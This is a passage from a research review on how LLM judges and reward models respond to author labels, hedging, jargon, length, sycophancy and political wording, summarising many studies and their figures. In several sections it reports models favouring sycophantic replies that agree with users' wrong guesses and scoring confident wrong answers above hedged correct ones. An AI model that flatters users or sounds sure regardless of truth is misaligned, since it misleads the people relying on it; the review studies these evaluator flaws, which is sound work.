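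Poor fit is a likely but unproven explanation, because Loi's experiment did not vary expected position separately from familiarity or expertise. One objection to Germani and Spitale's study is that it asked models how far they agreed with a statement, and a model may disagree with a well-argued text without misjudging it. Loi's experiment answers this objection because it measured argument strength, which is closer to what LLM judges usually rate, and the author's name affected those ratings too.

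### Other tests on LLM judges

Judges seem to react much less to gender and race than to markers of status. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six LLM judges pairs of answers with contrasting labels, such as "male" and "female", then swapped the labels. Swapping gender labels changed the share of cases in which a judge chose the first answer by between −6 and +4 percentage points, with no consistent direction. Changes for black and white authors were also small and mixed. With only 100 pairs per dataset, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

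Labelling one author educated and the other uneducated had far larger effects. On creative writing, swapping the labels changed Qwen3-235B's choices by 74 points and Claude 3 Haiku's by 65, but GPT-4o's by only 8. The judges also had to explain their choices, and education appeared in just 13% of Qwen3-235B's explanations for creative writing. On factual questions, race appeared in 46% of the same model's explanations, although the race labels barely changed its choices. A judge's explanation is therefore unreliable evidence of whether a label influenced its choice.

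Tests of LLMs as peer reviewers also find stronger effects of status than of gender. In *Justice in Judgment* (2025), models favoured authors from prestigious institutions, senior researchers and people with long publication records, while their gender preferences were less consistent. In an experiment on more than 1,000 economics papers, reported in *Prestige over merit* (2025), LLMs could tell good papers from bad ones but still rated the same papers higher under the names of top male authors and elite institutions than with no name. That comparison combines gender with fame, so it cannot isolate the effect of gender.

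*Justice in Judgment* also examined "soft" scores, which take account of the probabilities a model assigns to different ratings, not just the rating it outputs. These scores showed preferences even where the final ratings looked neutral. Similarly, Hofmann and colleagues found hidden associations with dialect in models that spoke well of African Americans.

*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon as judges. Popov used four of his own documents and changed only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen". Each judge rated the writing quality of each document from 0 to 10, 152 times under each name. On average, the Claude and Gemini models scored the documents 0.05 points lower under "Chen" than under "Sergey", while GPT-6.1 Sol showed no measurable difference.

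Larger effects in opposite directions partly cancel out in these averages. Gemini 4 Argon gave "Chen" 0.24 points more than "Sergey" for an answer to an economics exam question, but 0.35 points less for part of a popular book. Across all six filenames, some of which named chatbots, the largest gap for a single document was 0.85 points, from Claude Sonnet 5.5. That is 44% of the difference between that model's average ratings for the best and worst documents, but it could easily have changed the order of two documents of similar quality.

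The effect also depends on how the judge receives the name. For the exam answer, adding "Claude" to the filename raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's average rating from 3.56 to 4.25 in the main experiment. When Popov submitted the same text through a different interface, the two ratings were 5.57 and 5.58. When the document was an uploaded file, the name lowered the rating from 4.77 to 4.49. A bias measured in one setup may disappear or change direction in another.

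Labels sometimes affect LLM judges less than they affect people. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. Comments with logical fallacies averaged 3.35 among people told that a human had written them, 2.53 among people told that an AI had, and 2.40 among people told nothing. Labels made little difference to ratings of sound comments. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments, and their ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels. The comments were on fairly neutral subjects, which would have limited the kind of clash between source and position that Loi describes.

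### When identity is evidence

The invariance criterion applies to an identity marker only if the marker is irrelevant to the question. In Demir and colleagues' set of 2,582 prompt pairs, 67% called for the same answer whatever the person's race or gender, and 15% called for different answers. For example, a request for notable female filmmakers needs different names from a request for male ones, and some health risks differ by sex. For the remaining 18%, such as a request for advice before a blind date, either approach was acceptable. A reward model that gave every reply the same score under both prompts would score replies incorrectly on the 15% of pairs that call for different answers.

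A separate issue is whether an author's identity gives a reader grounds to believe the text. Loi distinguishes verification, where a judge can check a claim directly, from testimony, where the judge must rely partly on the source. A mathematical proof is equally valid whoever wrote it, but a claim that the police arrive late is more credible from an emergency dispatcher. First-hand experience can also add credibility, as when a woman describes how a clinic treats its female patients.

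By this standard, the effect of education labels on judges of creative writing is hard to defend. The judge can read the whole story, so the author's schooling adds no evidence of its quality. It is more reasonable for a label to influence the judge when the judge cannot check a factual answer. Yet across all their labels, Marioriyad and colleagues found a larger average effect on stories (23 points) than on factual answers (18 points).

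Deference to experts is harder to assess. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), models answered questions after seeing a suggested answer. The suggestion influenced them much more when it was attributed to human experts than to friends or other LLMs. Suggestions attributed to experts were no more reliable than the others, so deference also led the models to wrong answers. But the models had no evidence of this, and outside an experiment experts are usually a better guide than friends. The mistake would be to follow the expert on a question that the model could have answered correctly without help.

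A model can also respond to a source in the opposite way from what the evidence about that source supports. A Chinese citizen who publicly supports Taiwan's independence may face serious consequences, which is some reason to think the view is sincere. Loi calls this a costly signal and argues that it can make testimony more credible if the attribution is genuine. DeepSeek Reasoner instead lowered its agreement to zero. It may be reasonable to doubt that such a person wrote the statement, but that doubt doesn't change the strength of the argument for independence.

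A preference model usually can't verify an identity marker. Anyone can type "I am a doctor", and a chatbot that does so is lying. Even where real expertise would justify more trust, a reward model that gives extra points for claiming expertise creates an incentive to claim it falsely. For chatbot replies, the safest approach is to give no bonus for a human identity marker and to penalize it if the reply presents it as true.

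## Experiments that change jargon, hedging and tone

Reward models mostly score chatbot replies, which seldom use AAE or state a gender. Those replies differ much more in how long, technical, confident or flattering they are, so a preference for one of these styles could shape much of what a chatbot learns to write. However, changing these attributes often also changes the claims in a reply.

### Five attributes of chatbot replies

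In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), using 100 questions for each. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated questions that state an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used research questions about language processing, where a vague answer is clearly worse.

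GPT-4o wrote the replies and rewrote each of them twice, following the RATE method. Four reward models scored the results. They had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same preference data. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and three people also chose between the two replies in each pair. Crowdworkers judged four of the attributes, and the researchers judged vagueness themselves because it required expertise.

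Their illustration of jargon answers a question about the health benefits of exercise:

| Benefit | Plain reply | Reply with jargon |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" | "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis through systolic/diastolic regulation" |
| Weight | "and body weight" | "and promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization" |

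The next table gives the reward models' skew towards the reply with more of each attribute, and their miscalibration (disagreement with the human majority).

| Attribute | Reward models' skew | Human skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| List structure | 89.5% | about the same | 12.6% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | above 50% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | below 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | above 50% |
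| Sycophancy | slightly below the human figure | about 50% | 40.6% |

The limit for length follows from the other figures and the average over all five attributes, which was 39.4%.

A skew of 47.5% means that the reward models were, on average, close to indifferent to jargon, while people disliked it. Miscalibration was above 50%, so the models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs. Choices unrelated to people's would have disagreed on about 49%, so the models predicted people's choices no better than chance. Indifference to jargon is correct by the invariance criterion, but the models should have penalised it here, because these were everyday questions and a reader who asks about exercise has good reason to prefer the plain reply.

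The LLM judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic reply in about 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. The human raters agreed with one another on sycophancy no more often than chance would predict (74.1%, against about 75%), so their near-even split probably reflects indifference or divided tastes.

The result for vagueness may partly reflect structure. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example, the specific reply is continuous prose that names particular language models, while the vague one is a series of headed points such as "Diverse Applications". Reward models that choose the more structured reply nine times out of ten might have picked the vague one for its layout. The rewriting instructions called for an overview that "sounds comprehensive" and did not require GPT-4o to keep the format fixed.

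### Hedging a correct answer

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, the first benchmark of how LLM judges treat phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". In the first part, which has 2,000 items, a judge gets a question, a reference answer and a chatbot's answer, and decides whether the chatbot was right. In the second, which has 823 items, the judge picks the correct one of two replies to an instruction.

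The researchers took the 20 expressions of certainty and the 20 expressions of doubt that chatbots use most often. GPT-4o added them to the answers, and people checked that the results sounded natural. The phrases had nothing to do with whether an answer was right, so a good judge should have ignored them. The table shows how often five judges gave the right verdict. The first two columns of figures cover 844 correct answers written by GPT-4, and the last two cover the pairs.

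| Judge | Single answer, plain | Single answer, hedged | Pair, both plain | Pair, only the correct answer hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Hedging lowered accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons. The last column tests the strong thesis, because there the judge must choose between a hedged correct answer and a plain wrong one. Llama 3 8B chose the wrong answer more than half the time. The other four judges usually chose the correct one, although hedging lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo by 16 to 19 points.

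Expressions of certainty, such as "I am confident that", did not help either. They left the judges' accuracy on the 844 correct answers unchanged or lowered it by up to five points. These judges preferred answers that did not comment on how sure the writer was, and they penalised doubt most.

Small penalties can reverse a ranking when two systems are close. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers only, its win rate fell to 22.8%. A chatbot trained to admit doubt could therefore rank below a worse one on an automatic leaderboard.

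People did much better on a sample of the single answers. Nine annotators, three for each version, marked 100 answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and confident answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. They had the reference answer, so the task was largely matching, but GPT-4o had it too and still lost 19 points on the correct answers.

Tone sways people more when they have no reference answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier studies in which hedging lowered readers' trust and a confident tone raised it, even when the answer was wrong. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had to look up the facts themselves, and they missed most of the errors in authoritative-sounding text. Human preference labels usually come from people who also lack a reference answer.

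### Newer reward models

Newer reward models have the same weakness as the older judges in EMBER. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each model scored answers to questions from four standard test sets, with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

The researchers held that a reward model should take hedging into account, ranking a plain correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. The Brier score, a standard way of grading forecasts, gives the same order. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. If, for illustration, a plain answer conveys 95% confidence and a hedged one 60%, the four scores are 0.0025, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.90.

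The five reward models departed from this order in the middle. When the correct answer was hedged, the share of cases in which they scored it above a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

| Reward model | Average drop in accuracy (points) | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong one, school mathematics | Same, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 9.4 | 32.0% | 46.0% |
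| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | 30.6 | 25.4% | 30.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 23.1 | 47.1% | 55.6% |
| AllenAI Llama 3.1 8B | 22.6 | 35.1% | 56.8% |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1 | 26.5% | 46.3% |

On school mathematics, all five models scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged correct one more often than the reverse. This is among the clearest evidence for the strong thesis, since a few words of doubt outweighed correctness. However, the answers were bare statements such as "The answer is 12", so the hedge made up most of the text. A full solution would also give a reward model reasoning to evaluate.

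Hedged wrong answers also scored poorly. The Skywork Llama model, which led the leaderboard, scored a wrong answer higher with a hedge than without one in at most 10% of cases on every test set. A chatbot trained on these scores would get higher scores by sounding sure, whether or not it was right.

### Newer LLM judges

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested hedging in much longer texts, using 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a major AI conference. Half had been accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 wrote a high-confidence and a low-confidence version of each paper, with instructions not to change the evidence or the scope of any claim. Six LLMs, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reviewed each version separately. The confident versions consistently received better reviews across the six models.

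The comparison mostly measures the effect of added doubt. The original papers contained 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. The confident versions also used emphatic words somewhat more often (3.2 per 1,000 words, against 1.9 in the originals), but they were still much closer to the originals than the cautious versions were. As in EMBER, avoiding hedges may matter more for a writer than sounding bold.

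In a test closer to dialect, the same study also had Claude Opus 5 rewrite the papers in styles that linguists associate with native and non-native academic English, for example with a wider or narrower vocabulary. Both styles were grammatical. The reviewers' scores differed much less between these versions, and the effect varied from model to model. Current LLM judges therefore seem to react more to how sure a scientist sounds than to whether they sound like a native speaker, as long as the grammar is standard.

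### Length, agreement and the phrasing of model families

Fein and colleagues also found that a preference can reverse when developers try to remove it. They took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a model pad them to about 477. DeBERTa chose the correct solution over a wrong one 49.5% of the time when the correct one was concise, no better than guessing, and 83.7% of the time when it was padded. For the AllenAI model, padding lowered the rate from 81.2% to 56.2%. Its developers had trained it on data chosen to remove a preference for long replies, and it had come to penalise them. Reward models therefore no longer all prefer long answers.

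To test sycophancy, the researchers added the user's guess to each question, keeping only questions that the reward model could answer correctly without it. When the guess was wrong, the models gave their highest score to a reply that agreed with it in 24% to 63% of cases. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured flattery and agreement together, but here the favoured reply was false, so the fault is in how the models treat content.

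Fein and colleagues' last diagnostic concerns a kind of wording that readers would hardly notice. Language models have characteristic phrasing, and a reward model might favour the phrasing of a particular family. The researchers measured how typical a reply y to a prompt x was of a language model m:

s(m) = log( probability that m assigns to y, given x ) / (length of y in bytes)

typicality for m = s(m) − median of s over the other models

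Subtracting the median removes the part of the score that reflects text to which any model would assign a high probability. The researchers calculated typicality for ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, on 4,800 replies written by 24 models, and correlated it with each reward model's scores.

The correlations were weak on average, with a mean absolute value of about 0.1. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The strongest negative correlation was −0.23, between DeBERTa's scores and how typical the text was of Gemma 2 9B. Squaring a correlation gives a rough share of the variation it accounts for, so typicality accounts for about 1% of the variation in the ranking of replies on average and about 14% at most.

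This test compares different replies, rather than two versions of the same reply as in the tests of hedging, so text typical of a better model may score higher because it is better text. That would explain why four of the five reward models gave lower scores to text typical of the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but not why DeBERTa favoured the phrasing of Llama 2, an older family, over that of Gemma 2. The reward models did not simply favour the phrasing of related models either, since the Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B leaned more towards Qwen2.5 7B (0.25) than towards Llama 3.1 8B (0.19). Rewriting the same reply in the phrasing of each family would be a better test.

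### A register that made little difference

*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) provides evidence against a strong effect of register. Lai asked four LLMs to judge whether news articles were real or fake from the text alone. In the main comparison, where all the articles were real, GPT-5.2 called 20.9% of the entertainment stories fake, against 12.1% of the hard news. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a similar gap (17.5% against 7.4%), while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely called either kind fake.

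Lai had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 50 of the real entertainment stories in a sober, hard-news style, then gave both versions to all four models. If the breathless style of celebrity news caused the gap, the rewrites should have closed it.

| Model | Called fake, original | Called fake, rewritten | Errors corrected | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 2 | 7 |
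| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 0 | 1 |

No model made fewer errors after the rewriting, and GPT-5.2 made more. This is evidence against the idea that a formal register reliably makes a text more credible to an LLM. Lai suggests that some models are instead biased against the subject matter. In a sample of 85 errors, the models' explanations often described claims about private life as impossible to verify, or entertainment reporting as a weak source. But a model's explanation may not reflect what caused its answer, as Marioriyad and colleagues' results for education and race labels showed.

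The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The original error count was so low that there was little room for improvement, and a split of seven new errors to two corrections could easily be chance (p = 0.18 on a sign test). DeepSeek-V3.2 was also unstable. When Lai reran 249 stories that it had labelled fake, without changing a word, it labelled 94 of them differently, so its three corrections and three new errors may have nothing to do with register.

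The rewriting also removed content. The average story shrank from 231 words to 139, and only about half of the names of people, places and organisations remained. A report with fewer names is harder to check, which could have cancelled out any benefit from the sober tone. A real-or-fake verdict also changes only if the model's estimate crosses a threshold, so it would miss smaller shifts that would show up in a reward model's score.

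### Which attributes are pure wording?

An attribute can be treated as pure wording if changing it could not affect whether the text is true. List structure passes this test, since numbering the benefits of exercise changes none of them. The reward models strongly preferred lists, but this largely matched the preferences of people, who may find lists easier to read.

Adding jargon to a reply mostly preserves its content. "Hemodynamic homeostasis" roughly means healthy blood pressure, and a doctor would accept both sentences. But "adipocyte lipolysis" means the breakdown of fat in fat cells, a mechanism that the plain reply doesn't mention. If exercise reduced weight in some other way, only the plain reply would be true. A rewriter can avoid such additions by replacing terms one at a time, so the problem is with this example rather than with jargon in general.

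Making a reply longer leaves its content unchanged only if the extra words are padding. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example, the longer reply recommends at least 30 minutes of activity a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol, and the short reply does neither. Flattery adds a claim about the user, such as that their question was insightful. Agreeing with the user's opinion can change the position itself.

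Making a reply vaguer changes its content. "Exercise helps with weight" could be true even if exercise had no effect on the visceral fat mentioned in the specific version. The rewriting instructions asked for replies that assert less about each point, so when a reward model scores the vague reply higher, that is an error about content. Bharadwaj and colleagues emphasise miscalibration above 50% for vagueness and jargon, but the vagueness half of that result is not about wording.

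Hedging is harder to classify as style or content. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), which tests whether reward models can adapt to a user's values and tastes, treats confidence as style, along with verbosity, reading difficulty and warmth. That fits hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", which add a claim about the speaker and leave the answer unchanged. "I'm not sure, but the first prime number after 50 is 53" still gives the correct answer. EMBER and Fein and colleagues both used such hedges, so a judge asked only about correctness should have ignored them.

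Words such as "may" and "tends to" weaken a claim. Macharla Vasu and colleagues illustrate their method by rewriting a passage from their own paper. The original says that their framework changes a paper's style "while preserving" its content. The cautious version changes this to "while seeking to preserve" it, which could be true even if the framework failed. The cautious papers scored 0.895 and the confident ones 0.965 on an automatic measure of factual consistency with the original, where 1 is the maximum. Deleting the hedges and emphatic words raised the cautious papers' score to 0.935. The lower rating that LLM reviewers gave to cautious papers may therefore be partly a fair response to weaker claims.

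## Experiments on political vocabulary and political positions

If a preference model favours one side of a political argument, it may be responding to that side's position or to the words its supporters use. Some studies have compared reward models' scores for opposing positions, but they let the vocabulary change along with the position. Others have swapped political terms in questions put to chatbots, but they measured the opinions the chatbots expressed rather than reward scores.

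### Left-leaning and right-leaning statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether reward models favour one political side. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of short statements, called TwinViews. The statements in each pair take opposing sides on the same topic.

| Topic | Left-leaning statement | Right-leaning statement |
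|---|---|---|
| Police reform | The police need reform because of "systemic racism" and officers' violence. | The police deserve support and stronger powers to keep "law and order". |
| Regulation | Businesses need more rules, for the sake of consumers and the environment. | Businesses need fewer rules, for the sake of innovation and growth. |

Three open-source reward models, all trained on ordinary preference data, each gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score, and the gap was wider in the larger models. Size may not be the cause, since the models also differed in training data and methods. But *Large Means Left* (2025) reports a similar trend in chatbots that answered questions from a German voting guide.

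The gap also varied by topic. The table shows how far left-leaning statements outscored right-leaning ones on each topic. Each figure combines the overall estimate from Fulay and colleagues' regression with the adjustment for that topic. The second column of figures covers 12 reward models, described below, that the researchers trained on facts. The two columns use different scales, so figures can be compared only within a column.

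| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Reward models trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 | 0.07 |
| Animal rights | 1.36 | 0.01 |
| Labour unions | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Death penalty | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| Immigration | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |

The ordinary reward models leaned left on every topic in the table except taxation, where the small lead for the right could be due to chance. The results differed too much between topics to come from a general preference for left-wing prose, but they might come from a preference for particular words, because each topic has its own vocabulary.

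Annotators' political opinions could explain the lean of the ordinary reward models. To reduce the influence of opinion, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones. They trained language models of three sizes on each of four datasets, which covered science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple machine-written facts. They removed the little political content they found, about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. Eleven of the 12 reward models still gave left-leaning statements a higher average score than right-leaning ones.

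Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that this lean follows from what developers want. They train models to avoid harm and unfairness, which are central concerns of the left, but not to respect authority, loyalty or tradition, which matter more to conservatives. They also train models to be honest, and so to contradict denials of climate change or vaccine efficacy, which are more common on the far right. If Hagendorff is right, the reward models are responding to content.

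Hagendorff cites the reward models trained on facts to support the argument about honesty, but the results by topic fit it poorly. Those models leaned left about three times as far on labour unions as on climate change, where the scientific consensus is much stronger. The ordinary reward models leaned furthest left on climate change, but almost as far on animal rights, which is mostly a question of values and may fit the argument about harm better. Neither argument rules out an effect of vocabulary, because Hagendorff does not compare different wordings of the same position.

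### Why these pairs mix position with vocabulary

The police statements in TwinViews differ in vocabulary as well as position. One contains "systemic racism" and the other "law and order", and few people would use both phrases approvingly. The regulation statements are more similar in form, but they give different reasons. A gap in scores could therefore come from the position, the reasons, the vocabulary or some combination.

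Fulay and colleagues report that they told GPT-3.5 to keep the statements as similar as possible in style and length, although the prompt in their appendix mentions neither. They also generated many differently phrased statements on similar topics to limit the influence of any single phrasing. This averages out random differences in phrasing, but not vocabulary that one side uses regularly. They acknowledge that they cannot entirely rule out a systematic difference in style.

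The researchers ran one check for lexical cues, on the reward models trained on facts. Words such as "not" might be more common in both false and right-leaning statements, in which case a reward model could learn to penalise those words and appear to penalise the politics. To test this, they trained a simple classifier on each dataset, using only sequences of up to three words. If the classifier also favoured left-leaning statements, such cues would be a likely cause of the reward models' preference for them.

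The classifier's results matched the reward models' lean for the machine-written facts but showed no clear relationship to it for the other three datasets. Fulay and colleagues conclude that stylistic cues do not explain most of the lean. However, the classifier could learn only from words in the factual datasets, while the reward models started from language models already trained on a huge amount of text. Those language models may have learned which political terms are common in encyclopedias and research papers. Training on facts could then raise the score of text that sounds like those sources, and the classifier would not detect this effect. The check also does not cover the three ordinary reward models.

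Style can even be mistaken for politics in a model's internal activity. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) scored a chatbot's internal activity on 84 prompts using a partisan scale. On 83 of them, the largest contribution to the score came from a feature that responds to formal, structured text with numbered points and citations. Eighteen of the 20 tweets that activated the feature most were Republican, but they shared a format rather than a policy, so the researchers did not count it as a political signal.

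### Whose survey answers score highest

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared reward models with the American public. The test used 493 questions from Pew Research surveys, whose answer options contain much less partisan language than TwinViews. Seven reward models scored each option as a reply to the question. Elle converted the scores into percentages, as if each reward model were a population of respondents:

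share choosing option c = e^r(q, c) / sum of e^r(q, c′) over all options c′

These shares were then compared with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For a question with N ordered options, alignment is 1 − W / (N − 1), where W is the average number of steps the responses would have to move along the scale to turn one set of answers into the other. Identical answers give 1, and unanimous answers at opposite ends of the scale give 0.

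The reward models differed in how well they matched people overall, but they ranked the groups fairly consistently, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Elle reports that the models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with more extreme political ideologies were among the worst matches. Two of the seven reward models, OpenAssistant's and UltraRM, were also among the three that gave left-leaning TwinViews statements higher scores.

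These results don't necessarily conflict, because even a reward model that scored every answer equally would match some groups better than others. On a question with four options, its alignment would be 1 with a group that divided evenly among them, but only 0.5 with a group that unanimously chose an option at one end. Elle's ranking may therefore partly reflect how divided each group is, so it is weak evidence that the left-leaning scores disappear when the partisan vocabulary is removed.

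### Swapping contested terms

Changing a political term can affect people's opinions. According to *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), people whose local media followed the Associated Press in dropping "illegal immigrant" were less supportive of restrictive immigration policies. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested whether contested terms have a similar effect on language models.

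The researchers gave ten models questions on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. An LLM proposed pairs of contested terms, which the researchers reviewed. In one example, they asked how far a model agreed that the UK should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion". The other version of the question referred to "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation".

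The models answered on a five-point scale or in up to 50 words of their own, and three LLM judges placed the written answers on the same scale. The researchers labelled one side of each issue "pro", which was usually the liberal side, and the other "anti". They defined the effect as

effect = average stance with pro-side terms − average stance with anti-side terms

A positive effect means that the model moves towards the side whose terms it is given. The researchers ran a similar comparison for premises, where the question includes a claim that favours one side, such as that immigration lowers wages. The table shows the average effects in points on the five-point scale and how often a change of terms moved a model to the opposite side of the midpoint.

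| | Seven open-weight models | Three closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Contested terms, multiple choice | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| Contested terms, written answers | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Premises, multiple choice | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Premises, written answers | 1.68 | 1.22 |
| Stance reversed by terms, multiple choice | 24.0% | 7.3% |
| Stance reversed by terms, written answers | 9.8% | 1.2% |

Contested terms had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction on every model in both formats. Across the two formats, they reversed the stance in 16.9% of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones. Most of the closed models' reversals came from GPT-6 Luna, which reversed its stance in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite never exceeded 0.9% in that format. Three closed models are too few to establish that closed models in general are more stable.

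The reversal rates include movement in either direction, so random variation between answers could account for some of the reversals. The average effects are better evidence that terms shift models' answers towards a particular side. The shift differed greatly by topic, from 1.10 points for the war in Gaza to 0.28 for immigration.

Changing a question's premise affected written answers more than changing its terms, but it also changed the task. One question was how immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and its counterpart was how immigration lowers wages. A model that answers both as asked will explain two different claims, which doesn't necessarily mean that its position on immigration policy has changed.

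The multiple-choice premises also differ in substance. The open-weight models' average agreement was 4.29 with pro-side claims and 2.47 with anti-side ones, so they usually took the pro side in both cases. To favor the pro side equally in both, they would have had to average 1.71 on the anti-side claims, which is lower by the 0.76 shown in the table. Contested terms are a better test of vocabulary because the policy stays the same.

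### Are contested terms synonyms?

One objection is that contested terms differ in meaning. Calling the war an "unprovoked invasion" means claiming that Russia invaded and that nobody provoked it, neither of which is implied by "special military operation." "Kiev regime" implies that the government is illegitimate. If Russia did invade unprovoked, the case for military assistance is stronger, so a change in the answer could be a response to content.

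Macmillan-Scott and colleagues largely accept this. In their original plan, they assumed that the meaning could stay constant, but they now make a narrower claim. They argue that both items in each pair concern the same policy, and that the terms' implications are part of the political signal they want to test. They therefore interpret the results as sensitivity to loaded wording rather than to interchangeable words.

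This reply is enough to address their main concern, that people on opposite sides may get different answers about the same policy, but it doesn't show that wording alone causes the difference. The models already have information about the war in Ukraine, and the user's choice of label adds no new facts, which is one reason to think the models aren't simply updating on new facts. But agreeing with a statement can also mean accepting its description. A model that supports aid to Ukraine might be less likely to endorse a sentence that calls the government a "regime".

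Written answers let a model reject the label and still support the policy. For nine of the ten models, terms had a smaller effect in this format, as we would expect if the objection is right, though the formats also differ in other ways. The small effect for immigration also fits the objection. "Undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants" refer to broadly the same people, and they differ less than "invasion" and "operation" do. But this is only one topic, and the average covers several pairs of terms. Grouping all the pairs by how much their claims differ would be a better test.

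### Changing only the grammar

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, avoided contested terms by changing sentence structure. They started with 239 policy statements from voting guides, one of which says that event organisers should be able to request a vaccination certificate. Qwen3 8B rewrote the statements in four ways that should keep the meaning, and the researchers checked every rewrite by hand:

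- The passive makes the certificate the subject of the sentence.
- An it-cleft begins "It is the vaccination certificate that".
- A wh-cleft begins "What the organizers of events should be able to request".
- A support verb construction replaces "request" with "make a request for".

Four open-weight models rated their agreement with each version on a seven-point scale, 30 times per version. The analysis separated the variance in the ratings into three parts: differences between policies, differences between phrasings of the same policy, and random differences between repeated answers. The table shows typical differences between two ratings, calculated as the square root of twice the variance.

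| Model | Different policy | It-cleft | Passive | Support verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.14 | 1.23 | 1.11 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.61 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.30 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The figures for a different policy come from the it-cleft comparison. The wh-cleft, which the table omits, had a slightly smaller effect than the it-cleft in all four models. Changing the policy always moved the rating more than changing the grammar did. For these models and rewrites, that is evidence against a version of the strong thesis about stated opinions. Grammar still had a considerable effect, since an it-cleft typically moved the rating more than half as far as a different policy did.

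Some of that movement may reflect a change in meaning. "It is the vaccination certificate that organisers should be able to request" suggests that they should not be able to request anything else, which the original does not. Replacing "request" with "make a request for" adds no such suggestion, and it had the smallest effect in all four models. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in meaning may remain.

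They also tested negations and opposites, where a consistent model should switch sides. Models made more errors on these than on rewrites that preserved the meaning. Across all six kinds of rewrite, the share of clear stances that were on the wrong side ranged from 3.5% to 27.0% for Gemma 3 4B and from 0% to 14.3% for Qwen3 14B. Some models therefore agreed with both a policy and its negation, which means they failed to follow the content.

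A grammatical rewrite can move individual answers without favouring either party. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found that models leaned centre-left on Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliamentary motions, and that this lean stayed stable when the researchers paraphrased the prompts. Small shifts in different directions can cancel out in an average over many motions, but shifts caused by contested terms do not, because they follow the side whose terms appear in the question.

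### Answering and scoring

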